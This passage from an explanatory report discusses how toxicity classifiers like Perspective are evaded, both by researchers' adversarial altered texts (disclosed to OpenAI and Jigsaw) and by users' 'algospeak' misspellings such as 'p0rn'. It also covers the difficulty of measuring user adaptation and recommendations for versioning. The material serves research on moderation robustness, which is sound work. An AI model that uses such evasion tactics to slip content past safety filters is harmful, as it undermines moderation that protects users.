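The attack experiment didn't include altered harmless texts, so it can't show how often a stricter detector would wrongly flag them. The researchers informed OpenAI and Jigsaw, and both acknowledged the report, but the paper doesn't include a retest. A retest would need to rerun the attacks to generate new altered texts, since the companies may have trained on the original ones.

### Users who adapt to moderation

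Ordinary users also change how they write when a filter blocks them. AlgorithmWatch reports that early message boards filtered words such as "porn", so users wrote "p0rn" or "pron" instead. People now often call such substitutes "algospeak", a term that also covers correctly spelled code words. Users can invent them without access to scores, just by noticing which posts disappear.

It is difficult to judge a classifier by the posts it catches on a live site, because users may change how they write in response. If retraining teaches it the common misspellings of an insult, they may move to a code word, much as Kirk's annotators turned from emoji substitutions to irony. A classifier that did well on last year's posts would then do badly on this year's. Le's collection of misspellings written by people doesn't show how many were responses to moderation, since many writers misspell words for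 emphasis or as a joke.

To measure how users adapt to a filter, researchers would need to follow the same users before and after a known change to it, preferably alongside similar users on a site whose filter stayed the same. Otherwise, a new spelling might be a passing fashion rather than an attempt to evade the filter. Such a study is almost impossible for outsiders when updates are silent, as Perspective's are, because they don't know when the filter changed.

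Hartmann and colleagues recommend that any successor to Perspective document and version its design decisions. For studying unseen attacks, the most useful record would list the kinds of altered text in each version's training data. Companies could also keep old versions available so that researchers could test a new attack on the same day against the models from before and after an update.
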